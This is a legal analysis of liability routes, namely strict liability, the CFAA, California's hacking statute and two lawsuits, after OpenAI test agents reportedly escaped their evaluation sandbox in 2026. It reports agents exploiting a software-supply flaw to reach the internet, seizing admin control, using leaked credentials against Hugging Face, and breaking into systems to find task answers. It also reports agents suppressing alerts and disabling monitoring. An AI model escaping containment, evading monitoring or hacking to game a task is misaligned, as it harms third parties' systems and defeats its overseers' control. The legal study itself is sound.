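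Weil would prefer legislatures to make these changes, because developers respond to the liability they expect and courts may take years to clarify it. New statutes usually apply only to later events, so an organisation harmed in 2026 would have to persuade a court that the existing law of abnormally dangerous activities covers its case.

### From *Rylands v Fletcher* to the American rule

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities began with a flooded coal mine. In the early 1860s John Rylands had a reservoir dug to supply his cotton mill in Lancashire. Old mine shafts under the site connected with Thomas Fletcher's workings nearby. The water broke through, and Fletcher had to close his mine. He won in the House of Lords in 1868, although neither Rylands nor anyone else had known about the connection.

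Mr Justice Blackburn had stated the rule in a lower court two years earlier. Someone who brings onto his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at his peril, and must normally pay for the natural consequences if it gets out. In the Lords, Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. The judges may have had recent disasters in mind. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) notes that two bursts at much larger reservoirs had killed more than 300 people in little over a decade.

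The parallel with an escaped agent is close. OpenAI assembled something dangerous for its own purposes and tried to confine it, and the agents got out through a flaw the company did not know about. Deven Desai, a business law professor at Georgia Tech, suggests in *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026) that victims could use this line of cases when a company loses control of software it meant to keep isolated.

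English courts have since narrowed the rule. The defendant must have been able to foresee the type of harm, but need not have been able to foresee how it would happen, and the rule now covers little more than isolated escapes from land. A company whose data sits on rented servers would have trouble bringing a claim under a rule about neighbouring landowners. UK Human Rights Blog says there is a case for extending the rule to AI but considers an extension unlikely, because negligence law could deal with most of the reported incidents.

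In the United States, most states turned *Rylands* into a broader rule about dangerous activities. The main statements of this rule are in the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of American case law, which courts often follow but are not bound by. Section 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1977) makes anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity liable for the resulting harm to people, land or goods, even if they took the utmost care. Section 520 lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify. The judge, not the jury, weighs them together, and a claimant does not need all six. California courts generally use this list.

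The table applies the factors to a developer that tests a model with strong hacking ability, turns off its usual filters, and takes reasonable steps to isolate the machines.

| Factor in section 520 | Application to the test | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|
| A high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or goods | Four leading developers have reported intrusions, but none has reported injuries or damaged equipment | Toward strict liability if intrusion counts as harm to property; otherwise uncertain |
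| Likelihood that any harm will be great | The known losses look modest, though the same abilities could disable a hospital or a utility | Moderately toward strict liability |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Filters are off by design and containment can have unknown flaws, but the developer may be able to disconnect the machines completely | Disputed |
| The activity is not in common usage | Few organisations run such tests on the most capable models | Toward strict liability, for now |
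| The activity is inappropriate to its location | An agent with a route to the internet can do the same damage from almost anywhere | Close to neutral |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | The tests help people defend computers and decide whether a model is safe to release | Against strict liability |

### Whether care would have been enough

The third factor creates an awkward choice for victims of the July intrusion. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a tank car near Chicago, and the railroad sued the manufacturer that had shipped it. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability. He reasoned that negligence law was adequate because nothing about the chemical made a leak unavoidable, and ordinary care in maintaining and inspecting the car could have prevented it.

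OpenAI could make the same argument. The more a victim proves about missed warnings in May and early July, the more the intrusion looks like an accident that ordinary care would have prevented. A claimant can plead both negligence and strict liability and let the court choose, but evidence that supports one theory will often weaken the other.

Porcaro's position is stronger if even careful testers cannot reliably contain their agents. He mentions a report from Britain's AI Security Institute that a model tried to break into the institute's own evaluation systems to find the answers to an impossible task. The attempt shows that models will attack a test environment, but not that they will defeat a good one. A developer could cut the risk drastically by keeping the test machines off any network. OpenAI's environment had no open internet access, but the agents found a flaw in its channel for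 bringing in software. A court would want to know whether the developer could have loaded all the software beforehand. If a realistic test needs a live connection, some risk remains and the factor favours the victim.

### The value of the tests

Several courts have refused to call an activity abnormally dangerous because the community needs it. Hacking tests have an obvious claim to that treatment.

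Weil answers that those who carry out a useful activity should still pay for the damage it does. If developers produce benefits they can't charge for, the government can reward them with grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that subsidies would have to be extremely precise, because a general grant would not stop a developer from making its model refuse useful requests that might lead to a lawsuit. He doubts that any legislature could design a subsidy for each desirable response. He also points out that liability has probably driven valuable products such as vaccines off the market.

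His objection about precision is less convincing for a hacking test than for a chatbot. A public agency could commission a specific test and agree a price that covers the developer's insurance. Until one does, however, strict liability for testing could lead a company to run fewer tests and release a model whose abilities it understands less well.

### Common usage

The Restatement (Third) of Torts (2010) replaces the six factors with two requirements in section 20. The activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The activity's value and location are no longer separate factors.

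This simpler test isn't always easier for the claimant to meet. Common usage, which was only one consideration in section 520, rules out strict liability under section 20. The first requirement also takes account of care by potential victims, so OpenAI could again point to the exposed credentials on the four accounts. That argument would not help a developer whose agent found a flaw that no one knew about.

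Ryan Calo predicted, according to Axios, that courts would probably not apply strict liability to AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. More than a billion people now use AI, so a court asked to judge "AI development" could easily find it both useful and common. Developers could point to power lines as a comparison. Only a few companies operate them, but the commentary to the Third Restatement treats them as common because they run through the whole community.

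A victim could reply that Calo's doubt concerns the wrong activity, and ask the court to judge tests of powerful hacking agents without their usual filters. Hardly anyone runs such tests, and most people would never encounter one unless something went wrong. The Conversation makes a similar point about "rogue" AI that is not available to most people. *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948) is a useful California precedent. An exterminator filled a basement with cyanide gas, which seeped upstairs and injured a man at work. Fumigators often used the gas, but the state's Supreme Court held that this was not common usage, because they were few and their work was specialised. Pest control itself was ordinary, but the court looked at the method that had caused the injury.

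This reply may weaken over time. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more developers, including some outside the United States, learn to build such models. Once thousands of security teams run unfiltered hacking agents, the practice would no longer be rare. Something similar happened with aviation, which the first Restatement treated as ultrahazardous in 1938. Many courts later went back to negligence for damage on the ground as aircraft became safer and more common.

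### Defining the activity

Limiting strict liability to in-house hacking tests would largely avoid two problems Kahn warns about, that strict liability could curtail open-source development and that it could push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. Both concerns are mostly about released models. Because no buyer is involved when a company runs its own test, the narrow rule would also avoid a line of cases Ramakrishnan cites, in which courts refused to treat selling dangerous things, such as guns, as abnormally dangerous. The courts reasoned that the danger came from how buyers used them.

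The definition still has to identify the dangerous tests. Ramakrishnan asks how a court would separate a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own from one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. He thinks any sensible line would depend on how much risk each ability creates and what justifies taking it, which courts consider more openly under negligence law. A legislature could choose a measurable threshold, such as a score on a standard hacking test, but developers would soon have models that scored just below it.

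The phrase "unsafeguarded testing" could weaken a strict liability claim. If it means testing without adequate isolation or monitoring, it describes carelessness, and a judge may reasonably ask why the claimant needs anything beyond negligence law. The claimant should therefore define the activity as running a capable hacking model without its filters, which a careful developer might deliberately choose to do. The question is then how much danger remains once the developer has contained the model properly.

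Even with a good definition, a judge may hesitate to add software development to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, which has grown slowly and consists mostly of physical operations such as blasting, storing explosives and spraying poisons. Weil has acknowledged that this would be a significant extension, though he thinks it follows from the reasons for having the category.

### The requirement of physical harm

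Porcaro admits that his proposal "isn't a slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally identified abnormally dangerous activities by their risk of injury and property damage, not of financial loss or stolen data. He expects courts to extend the doctrine most easily when an attack on computers causes physical harm. An agent that shut down the cooling in a warehouse full of medicines would fit the existing rule quite well. The known intrusions mostly involved copied data, misused credentials and staff time, much of which a court might classify as purely economic loss.

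Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting at a logging site frightened mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their young. Washington's Supreme Court accepted that blasting is ultrahazardous, but only because of flying debris and violent vibrations, so it ruled against the farmer. By the same reasoning, a judge could hold that hacking tests are abnormally dangerous because an agent might disable a hospital, and still reject a claim from a company that only had its files copied.

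A state legislature could remove the difficulty with a statute that expressly covers data theft and the cost of responding to it. Porcaro suggests that states take up the idea, since tort law is mostly their responsibility.

### Wild animals

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives a neighbour's pet tiger and dynamite as examples of things whose owner must pay for the harm they cause, however careful the owner was. Jack Nelson's comparison with a tiger in an unlocked cage, by contrast, was about carelessness. He told Tucker that it was "probably a decent framework", but was unsure he would go as far as calling the models tigers without locks. He also expected the argument over accountability to depend on what the companies knew and what guardrails they had, neither of which would matter under strict liability for wild animals.

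Section 22 of the Third Restatement makes the owner of a wild animal strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. An animal counts as wild if it belongs to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. The rule applies to the whole category, so the owner of a hand-reared tiger is liable even if the tiger had always been gentle.

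An agent running without filters resembles a captive tiger in some ways. It acts without instructions for each step, its owner can't fully predict it, and only containment protects strangers from it. But it usually attacks computer systems, and strict liability for wild animals applies to animals likely to injure people. AI models also have no settled categories like species, and the same model may be quite safe with its filters on and dangerous without them.

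Two related rules, both about animals, might suit the 2026 incidents better. The owner of an ordinarily safe animal, such as a dog, is strictly liable if it knew or had reason to know that this animal had unusually dangerous tendencies and those tendencies caused the harm. OpenAI's warning in late May would be like an earlier bite. OpenAI might reply that most capable agents behave this way, so the tendency was not unusual. That defence would be risky because it comes close to saying that capable agents are like wild animals, whose owners are strictly liable even without such knowledge.

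Under the other rule, the owner of livestock that wander onto a neighbour's land is traditionally strictly liable for the physical harm they cause, although some western states have relaxed this. Straying cattle seldom attack people, so the rule addresses intrusion and crop damage, which are closer to what happened to Hugging Face than a mauling is.

A court would have to extend the strict liability rules for animals by analogy to reach software. A judge willing to do that could more easily use the law of abnormally dangerous activities, which already covers new technologies in principle. The animal cases are more useful as evidence that strict liability is a familiar response to keeping something powerful that may get loose.

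### Product liability and research models

Product liability in the United States is also strict in some cases, and the victim does not have to be a customer. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a driver lost control of a new car, apparently because its drive shaft had come loose, and hit an oncoming vehicle. California's Supreme Court let the people in the other vehicle sue the manufacturer. It thought bystanders deserved at least as much protection as buyers, since they have no chance to inspect the product or choose a different one. An organisation hacked by a faulty commercial agent is in much the same position.

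Products liability is difficult to apply to a research model because nobody sold it. The Restatement rule covers businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a defective product, and Ramakrishnan lists a company's internal use of its models as outside the rule. California's leading case, *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), likewise concerns a manufacturer placing an article on the market. Courts have been flexible about the form of the transaction. In *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970), California applied strict liability to a company that had leased out a truck with a defective ladder, but Shell had still handed the truck to someone else. A developer that keeps a model on its own test machines has not handed it to anyone, and an escape is hardly a form of distribution.

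The reason for strict products liability also applies poorly to internal tests. Courts made sellers strictly liable partly because sellers profit from putting goods into circulation and can spread the cost of injuries across their customers through the price, and a prototype in a laboratory has no customers. A court might think that a poor reason to give the victim less protection, but it would probably look to negligence or the law of abnormally dangerous activities for a remedy.

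Even if a court accepted that the developer had distributed the model, it would still have to decide whether software is a product and whether the model was defective. Courts used to doubt that software is a product, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a chatbot app to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design. On defectiveness, the developer could argue that a model built for hacking is working as intended when it hacks, and the victim would answer that no sensible design includes attacks on strangers.

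According to UK Human Rights Blog, one of the two models in the July incident had already been released, so a victim could argue that OpenAI had put that model on the market. OpenAI would presumably answer that no customer was using the copy that escaped, and that the commercial version had filters the test version lacked. If an agent broke into a supplier's server while working for a paying customer, the developer could not make that argument, and the supplier could rely on *Elmore* as a bystander.

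## The case for using computer misuse laws

Legislatures wrote the hacking statutes to protect computers and data, and the statutes allow an owner to recover at least some of the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in, even if the loss is purely economic. In negligence, an organisation whose files an agent copied may recover nothing for such a loss, and strict liability for dangerous activities has traditionally required physical harm. The statutes also do not require the owner to establish a duty of care or show what precautions a reasonable developer would have taken.

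Supporters of this route argue that the law should treat an intrusion the same way whether a person or a company's agent carries it out, because the victim has to rebuild the same servers. If a human tester at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to an exercise, they argue, people would have called it hacking, and a company should not be better off because it gave the job to software. Tyler Whitmer founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September. He thinks it "extremely important that existing laws are enforced" against AI companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

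At least one court has already applied these laws to an AI agent. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, describes *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over an AI browser that kept shopping on Amazon through customers' accounts after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. The judge granted a preliminary injunction under existing law, though as of late July it was on hold during an appeal. Perplexity, however, meant its browser to enter those accounts. Using hacking laws against a developer like OpenAI is difficult mostly because it did not mean its agents to leave the test environment.

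### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is mainly a criminal statute, but section 1030(g) of Title 18 also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss because of a violation sue the violator for compensatory damages and an injunction. They must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The Act protects any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which covers practically every computer on the internet.

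govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* also requires a private claimant to show one of five factors. The usual one is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. An engineer whose time costs $100 an hour would reach that figure after 50 hours, so a company in Hugging Face's position should have no trouble, but the owner of one of the four accounts that OpenAI's models entered might struggle. Only the federal government can add together losses that related conduct causes on different computers, so owners of accounts on separate services probably could not pool their small losses. The other four factors, which require no minimum loss, are interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to a federal computer used for justice, defence or national security.

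The claimant then has to prove a violation. These are the provisions most relevant to an escaped agent:

| Provision | Required state of mind about getting in | Required result | Required state of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation | The intruder obtains information | None, because the claimant need not show damage |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program, code or command | Damage | Intentional |
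| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation | Damage | Reckless |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation | Damage and loss | None |

Hugging Face could easily prove most elements of a computer misuse claim, since the agents obtained private data and the company had to rebuild compromised machines. The main element left for a victim in this position to prove is that the access was intentional.

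Lack of authorisation is also easy to show for a break-in, since leaving a password exposed does not give others permission to use it. It is harder to show if an agent only collected pages from a public website. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the federal appeals court for California and other western states thought that collecting public web pages was probably not access "without authorization".

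The last sentence of section 1030(g) bars suits "for the negligent design or manufacture" of hardware, software or firmware. A developer could argue that a complaint about a leaky test environment is really about badly designed software. The victim can answer that it is suing over the break-in, but that answer works only if it can prove intentional access. If it can prove only carelessness, its claim is close to the kind Congress excluded. The bar applies only to CFAA claims, so the victim could still sue for negligence under state law.

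### California's hacking statute

The CDAFA, section 502 of California's Penal Code, is more favorable to plaintiffs. An owner or lessee of a computer or data has three years to sue over any damage or loss, with no $5,000 minimum. Compensation includes the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered or deleted anything (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024).

The statute lists fourteen offences. The broadest, in subdivision (c)(7), applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. Others cover copying data and introducing a "computer contaminant", meaning instructions designed, for example, to damage or transmit information without its owner's permission. Under the model jury instruction in Justia's *CACI No. 1812. Comprehensive Computer Data and Access Fraud Act*, a claimant who relies on the contaminant offence does not have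 to prove lack of permission as a separate element. LASST alleges that the agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential information, and that dataset might qualify as a contaminant.

All fourteen offences begin with "knowingly". In the Penal Code this means knowledge of the relevant facts, so a defendant can't avoid liability by saying it didn't know the access was illegal, though it can still say it didn't know about the access.

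The CDAFA also exempts acts reasonably necessary to a person's lawful work. OpenAI might invoke this exemption for its researchers, since their job was to run the evaluation. A victim would reply that the relevant act is the break-in, which was not reasonably necessary to anyone's work.

### *Morris* and the meaning of intent

The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He released it in November 1988 from a machine at MIT. He meant it to spread without slowing computers down, so it checked whether each one already had a copy. Administrators could have blocked the worm by making their machines falsely report a copy, so Morris had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. That rate was far too high, and computers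 crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Dealing with the worm cost individual sites between $200 and more than $53,000.

Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage. The federal appeals court in New York held that they had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, and it upheld his conviction. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argues that the case supports a claim against an AI developer because the worm did its damage without further direction from its creator.

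However, Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers and was wrong only about what would happen next. OpenAI built a test environment to contain its agents, so it can deny that it intended any access. In 1986, Congress changed the required state of mind for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally". OpenAI could cite the Senate report quoted in the *Morris* opinion, which explained that this change would exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also depends on what the intruder knew and intended.

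The same problem arises with *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), which Cohen and colleagues also cite. A federal court in Georgia found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update caused unintended damage. But Porsche had deliberately sent the update to its customers' cars.

Proponents' main argument relies on the word "recklessly" in (a)(5)(B). A company that disables a model's safeguards and leaves it some connection to the internet may well be reckless. But in that provision, recklessness applies only to the damage. The claimant must first prove intentional access, and disabling filters for a test that is meant to stay contained does not prove it.

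A victim might answer that OpenAI did intend hacking, though of a different target. Under the tort doctrine of transferred intent, a man who swings at one person and hits another is liable to the person he hit. But the doctrine requires an intent to commit a wrong, and attacking your own test machines is not a wrong.

### Employer-style liability

Another approach is to argue that the agents had the required knowledge, even if OpenAI's staff did not. An employer usually has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, including some it would never have allowed. In *Carr v. Wm. C. Crowell Co.* (1946), California's Supreme Court held a building contractor liable after one of its workers threw a hammer at another firm's employee in a quarrel about the job. An agent's breaking into a server to find the answers to a hacking exercise is at least as closely connected with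 its work as throwing the hammer was with the contractor's.

LASST's complaint uses this idea, alleging that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face, Lotz reported. The complaint also cites a report by the research nonprofit METR, which found that some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If a human employee had written that before a break-in, it would be strong evidence of knowledge.

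The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A judge would have to decide instead that a model can know something in the legal sense, and may be reluctant to be the first to do so.

The CFAA allows a suit only against "the violator", so it is unsettled whether employers are liable even for violations by human employees. In *Doe v. Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center* (2001), a federal judge in New Hampshire refused to hold a hospital liable for a trainee doctor who had looked through a patient's records, because the hospital had no criminal intent of its own. In *Charles Schwab v. Carter* (2005), a judge in Illinois let a similar claim go ahead, but that defendant had allegedly urged a competitor's employee to take the files, so OpenAI looks more like the hospital.

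Results would also vary between escapes. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, so the models may have treated the companies they hacked as part of the exercise. Those companies might struggle to show that even the agent "knew" the access was unauthorised.

### Causing access

The CDAFA's phrase "causes to be accessed" offers a more direct route. OpenAI chose the task, started the agents and left the filters off, so it caused the access in the ordinary sense of the word. Subdivision (j) goes further and treats a person who "causes, by any means" access to a computer in another jurisdiction as having accessed it personally. It was probably meant to settle where a remote hacker commits the offence, but its wording fits an escaped agent well.

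Causing access is an offence only if the defendant does it knowingly. Someone who forwards an email without realising it is infected has caused the infection but has not committed the offence. The CFAA is narrower. It covers causing the transmission of harmful code only if the defendant intends the damage, and its access offences do not mention causing access.

OpenAI could also cite the CDAFA's rule that, in a civil suit, a minor's conduct counts as the conduct of the parent or guardian who has control or custody. Legislators therefore knew how to make one party answer for another's hacking, but they did not write a similar rule for software.

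### Knowledge of earlier escapes

If an agent's knowledge does not count, the victim has to show that people at OpenAI had the required knowledge. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the accusation is that OpenAI knew its agents were "running amok".

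In the complaint's chronology, as Bot Mutiny reports it, agents reached the internet by 26 May through a flaw in Artifactory, a tool that supplied software to the sealed test machines. They took administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June. OpenAI took the compromised copy offline on 5 July and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents began using leaked Hugging Face credentials on 10 July.

Alston & Bird think ignored warnings and disabled safety controls could affect the analysis of intent, and that intent would otherwise be hard to prove when an agent does something nobody anticipated. They also discuss wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats people as knowing what they deliberately avoided finding out.

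The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, and that recklessness is not enough. The defendant in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. Restarting a test two days after a security incident may be reckless, but to show wilful blindness, LASST would need something like a message telling staff not to examine where the agents' traffic was going, and there is no public sign of one.

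The date OpenAI learned about the RubyGems attack would also matter. Constantin reports that the complaint lists an attack on RubyGems in May, which came to light only after July. If the people running the tests already knew that agents had broken into another organisation's systems, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it never expected a repeat. If they found out afterwards, the May attack is poor evidence of what they knew in July.

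California's allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times is better evidence of negligence than of intent. Tort law treats people as intending a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow. If each test has a 2% chance of an escape and a developer runs 200 tests, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The developer can be almost sure that an agent will escape eventually, but has no reason to expect it from any particular test. The commentary to the Third Restatement of Torts suggests limiting the rule to cases where the defendant knows that a particular person, or someone in a small group, will be harmed. Otherwise a railway that expects a few accidents every year would be committing intentional torts.

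### What section 1714.46 can supply

LASST also relies on section 1714.46, the ban on the autonomy defence, which began as the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025). The ban applies to companies that modified or used an AI as well as those that developed it.

The text fits LASST's case well except on knowledge, which the CDAFA makes an element of the claim, so LASST has to prove it. If OpenAI says that none of its staff knew about the break-in, it is denying that LASST has proved its case, as it could if a human contractor had done the hacking. Removing a defence does not ordinarily relieve a claimant of having to prove each element of the claim.

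The bill's history supports this reading. Business groups feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting evidence about causation or foreseeability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) answered that plaintiffs must still prove every element and that defendants may still rebut their evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) likewise concluded that the bill "does not alter the basis for liability". A later analysis by the California Legislature records that amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available. The final text allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

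The section does remove an argument about causation. A developer might otherwise argue that the agent's own decisions broke the link between the test and the break-in, and the California Legislature identified that sort of argument as the target in an earlier analysis. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego (2025), which sponsored the bill, drew a comparison to a dog-bite case, in which a negligent owner can't blame the dog. Both committees mentioned Air Canada. The airline had told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own mistakes, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered it to pay a passenger $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with such a defence.

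LASST's best argument is probably that the section also settles whose act the intrusion was. The Assembly committee described AI systems as "tools used by human beings" and not responsible actors. On that view, an agent's entry into a server is its developer's entry, much as a burglar enters a house when only his crowbar has crossed the windowsill. But a tool has no knowledge, so even if LASST can attribute the act to OpenAI, it still has to find a person who knew about it. The agent's "knowledge" might count too if the agent is more like an employee, but the committee's description points away from that. The section is also a state law, so it can't change what a claimant must prove under the CFAA.

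### The suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

The defendants in the September case are OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. LASST is representing itself alongside the law firm Gerstein Harrow. According to Constantin, CNBC said the suit appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm from its rogue systems. Whitmer said LASST sued because Hugging Face, the "obvious potential plaintiff", had not, which he attributed to "structural reasons".

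The CDAFA lets only owners and lessees sue, and LASST owns none of the computers involved. LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private claimant treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" business practice. It alleges three CDAFA breaches: knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing others to do so, taking or using data, and introducing a contaminant.

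LASST also alleges that OpenAI's practices were "unfair" because the company made unsafe decisions and left other people to bear the harm. Lotz reports that the complaint criticises OpenAI for disabling its cyber guardrails and setting agents tasks they could not solve as intended. A judge could accept the unfairness claim without finding that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in, although California courts have not agreed on one test of unfairness.

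To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, LASST must have lost money or property itself. LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours of work" from other projects to explain the incident to regulators, civil society and the public, and that it has given three briefings. *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* (Ordonez and Zahn, 2026) quotes LASST's claim that the incident "required" it to do this.

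That is an indirect injury, but California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health* (2023). A doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy it believed was harming its members and their patients. The court held that such costs can be enough if the organisation incurs them to protect an existing mission and would have incurred them even without a lawsuit. OpenAI could reply that LASST normally briefs regulators about dangerous technology. It could also dispute that section 1714.46 applies, since the section concerns harm to the plaintiff and the agents did nothing directly to LASST.

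LASST wants an injunction against "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, including through AI agents that OpenAI develops or uses. It also wants the court to bar OpenAI from unfair business practices and to award LASST its legal fees. Whitmer told Axios he hoped an injunction would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. But an order against knowing access might not have prevented the July attack if OpenAI did not know about it. An order against unfair practices could do more to protect potential victims if the court set out specific duties, such as shutting down a test as soon as an agent reaches the internet.

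In a brief public response, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the hack a serious incident, pointed to actions the company had taken since, and dismissed the suit as meritless. If OpenAI contests the case on the law, the obvious points to dispute are LASST's injury and OpenAI's knowledge.

### Trespass to chattels

The common law protected movable property, or chattels, from interference before hacking statutes existed. A person who intentionally uses or meddles with someone else's chattels and harms them commits trespass to chattels. In *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996), a California appeals court applied this tort to children who had overloaded a telephone company's system by using a computer to search for its access codes.

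Trespass to chattels has one advantage over the hacking statutes, because a trespasser must intend to deal with the property but need not know that it belongs to someone else. If I drive off in your car because I think it is mine, I have still interfered with it intentionally. Suppose a researcher deliberately directs an agent at a particular server, believing it to be part of a simulation when it belongs to a stranger. The mistake would be a strong defense to a CFAA claim, but not to a trespass claim. The trespass claim would be harder to win if the agent chose the target, because then nobody at the company intended to access that server.

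Proving harm is the other obstacle. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee sent critical emails to as many as 35,000 of the company's workers on six occasions. Intel lost in California's Supreme Court because the emails had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. The court did not count the time employees spent reading and blocking the emails. Hugging Face could point to compromised machines it had to rebuild, but the owner of an account whose contents an agent only read would probably lose.

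### Criminal charges

Criminal liability under these statutes requires the same states of mind. Prosecutors can also charge someone who wilfully causes another to commit a federal crime, but wilfulness is harder to prove than carelessness about containment. The FBI had not announced an investigation by late September, and former Justice Department officials disagreed about the prospects of a case.

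President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". Alston & Bird point out that the order does not expand the CFAA, so prosecutors would still have to prove intentional access. Cohen and colleagues advise companies that reduce safeguards for a test to record their assessment of the risk, the containment they relied on and who approved the decision, because such a record could rebut an accusation of recklessness. The record could also help a victim if it shows that someone predicted the escape and the company ran the test anyway.

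## The case for public enforcement over victims' suits

Public authorities can sue a developer in civil court as well as prosecute it, and some officials think these authorities, rather than individual victims, should hold AI companies to account. Their first reason is that an escaped agent can enter hundreds of systems, but most of the owners may lose only a few hours of staff time. If an agent costs 2,000 small websites $1,500 each, the total is $3 million, but hardly any owner would hire a lawyer to recover $1,500. A class action could combine the claims only if a lawyer found the owners and persuaded a judge that their cases were alike, whereas a state can bring one case over the whole episode.

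The danger also affects people no agent has reached. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. A company that buys extra monitoring because it fears escaped agents can't normally recover the cost in tort, since no agent has harmed it. A state can ask a court to remove the danger without having suffered a loss itself.

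Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, made a more general version of this argument in 1984. He argued that the threat of private suits deters poorly when harm is spread so widely that victims do not sue or cannot tell who caused it, and that safety rules set in advance work better in such cases. This supports regulation more directly than a lawsuit after the event, although an attorney general can ask a judge for an order that works like a rule for future conduct.

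### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November for public nuisance and breaches of the Unfair Competition Law. He alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI knew its models could find new flaws in computer networks and often behaved destructively or deceptively to finish a task. He also alleges that OpenAI left off the protections it puts on its public models, tested the agents in an environment they could exploit, and ignored or missed signs that they had got out. According to the state, OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies even though it has been warning the public about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

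The allegation that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack supports both claims. If true, it makes the way OpenAI ran the test look unreasonable, which helps to prove a nuisance. It also makes the company's public assurances that it tested models under strict control and with constant oversight look misleading. The state can prove that those assurances were misleading without showing that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing at Hugging Face, which is the hardest part of a claim under the hacking statutes.

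Bonta relies on other incidents too. The state alleges that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems in May and June and made about 17,000 edits to DseWiki (EconoTimes, *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches*, 2026). It also says that RubyGems stopped accepting new registrations from 12 to 16 May and that its administrators removed more than 500 packages. The state also cites two OpenAI publications from this autumn (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later its researchers found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

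The state and OpenAI disagree about how much the company has cooperated. Bonta accuses it of obstructing his investigation. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so.

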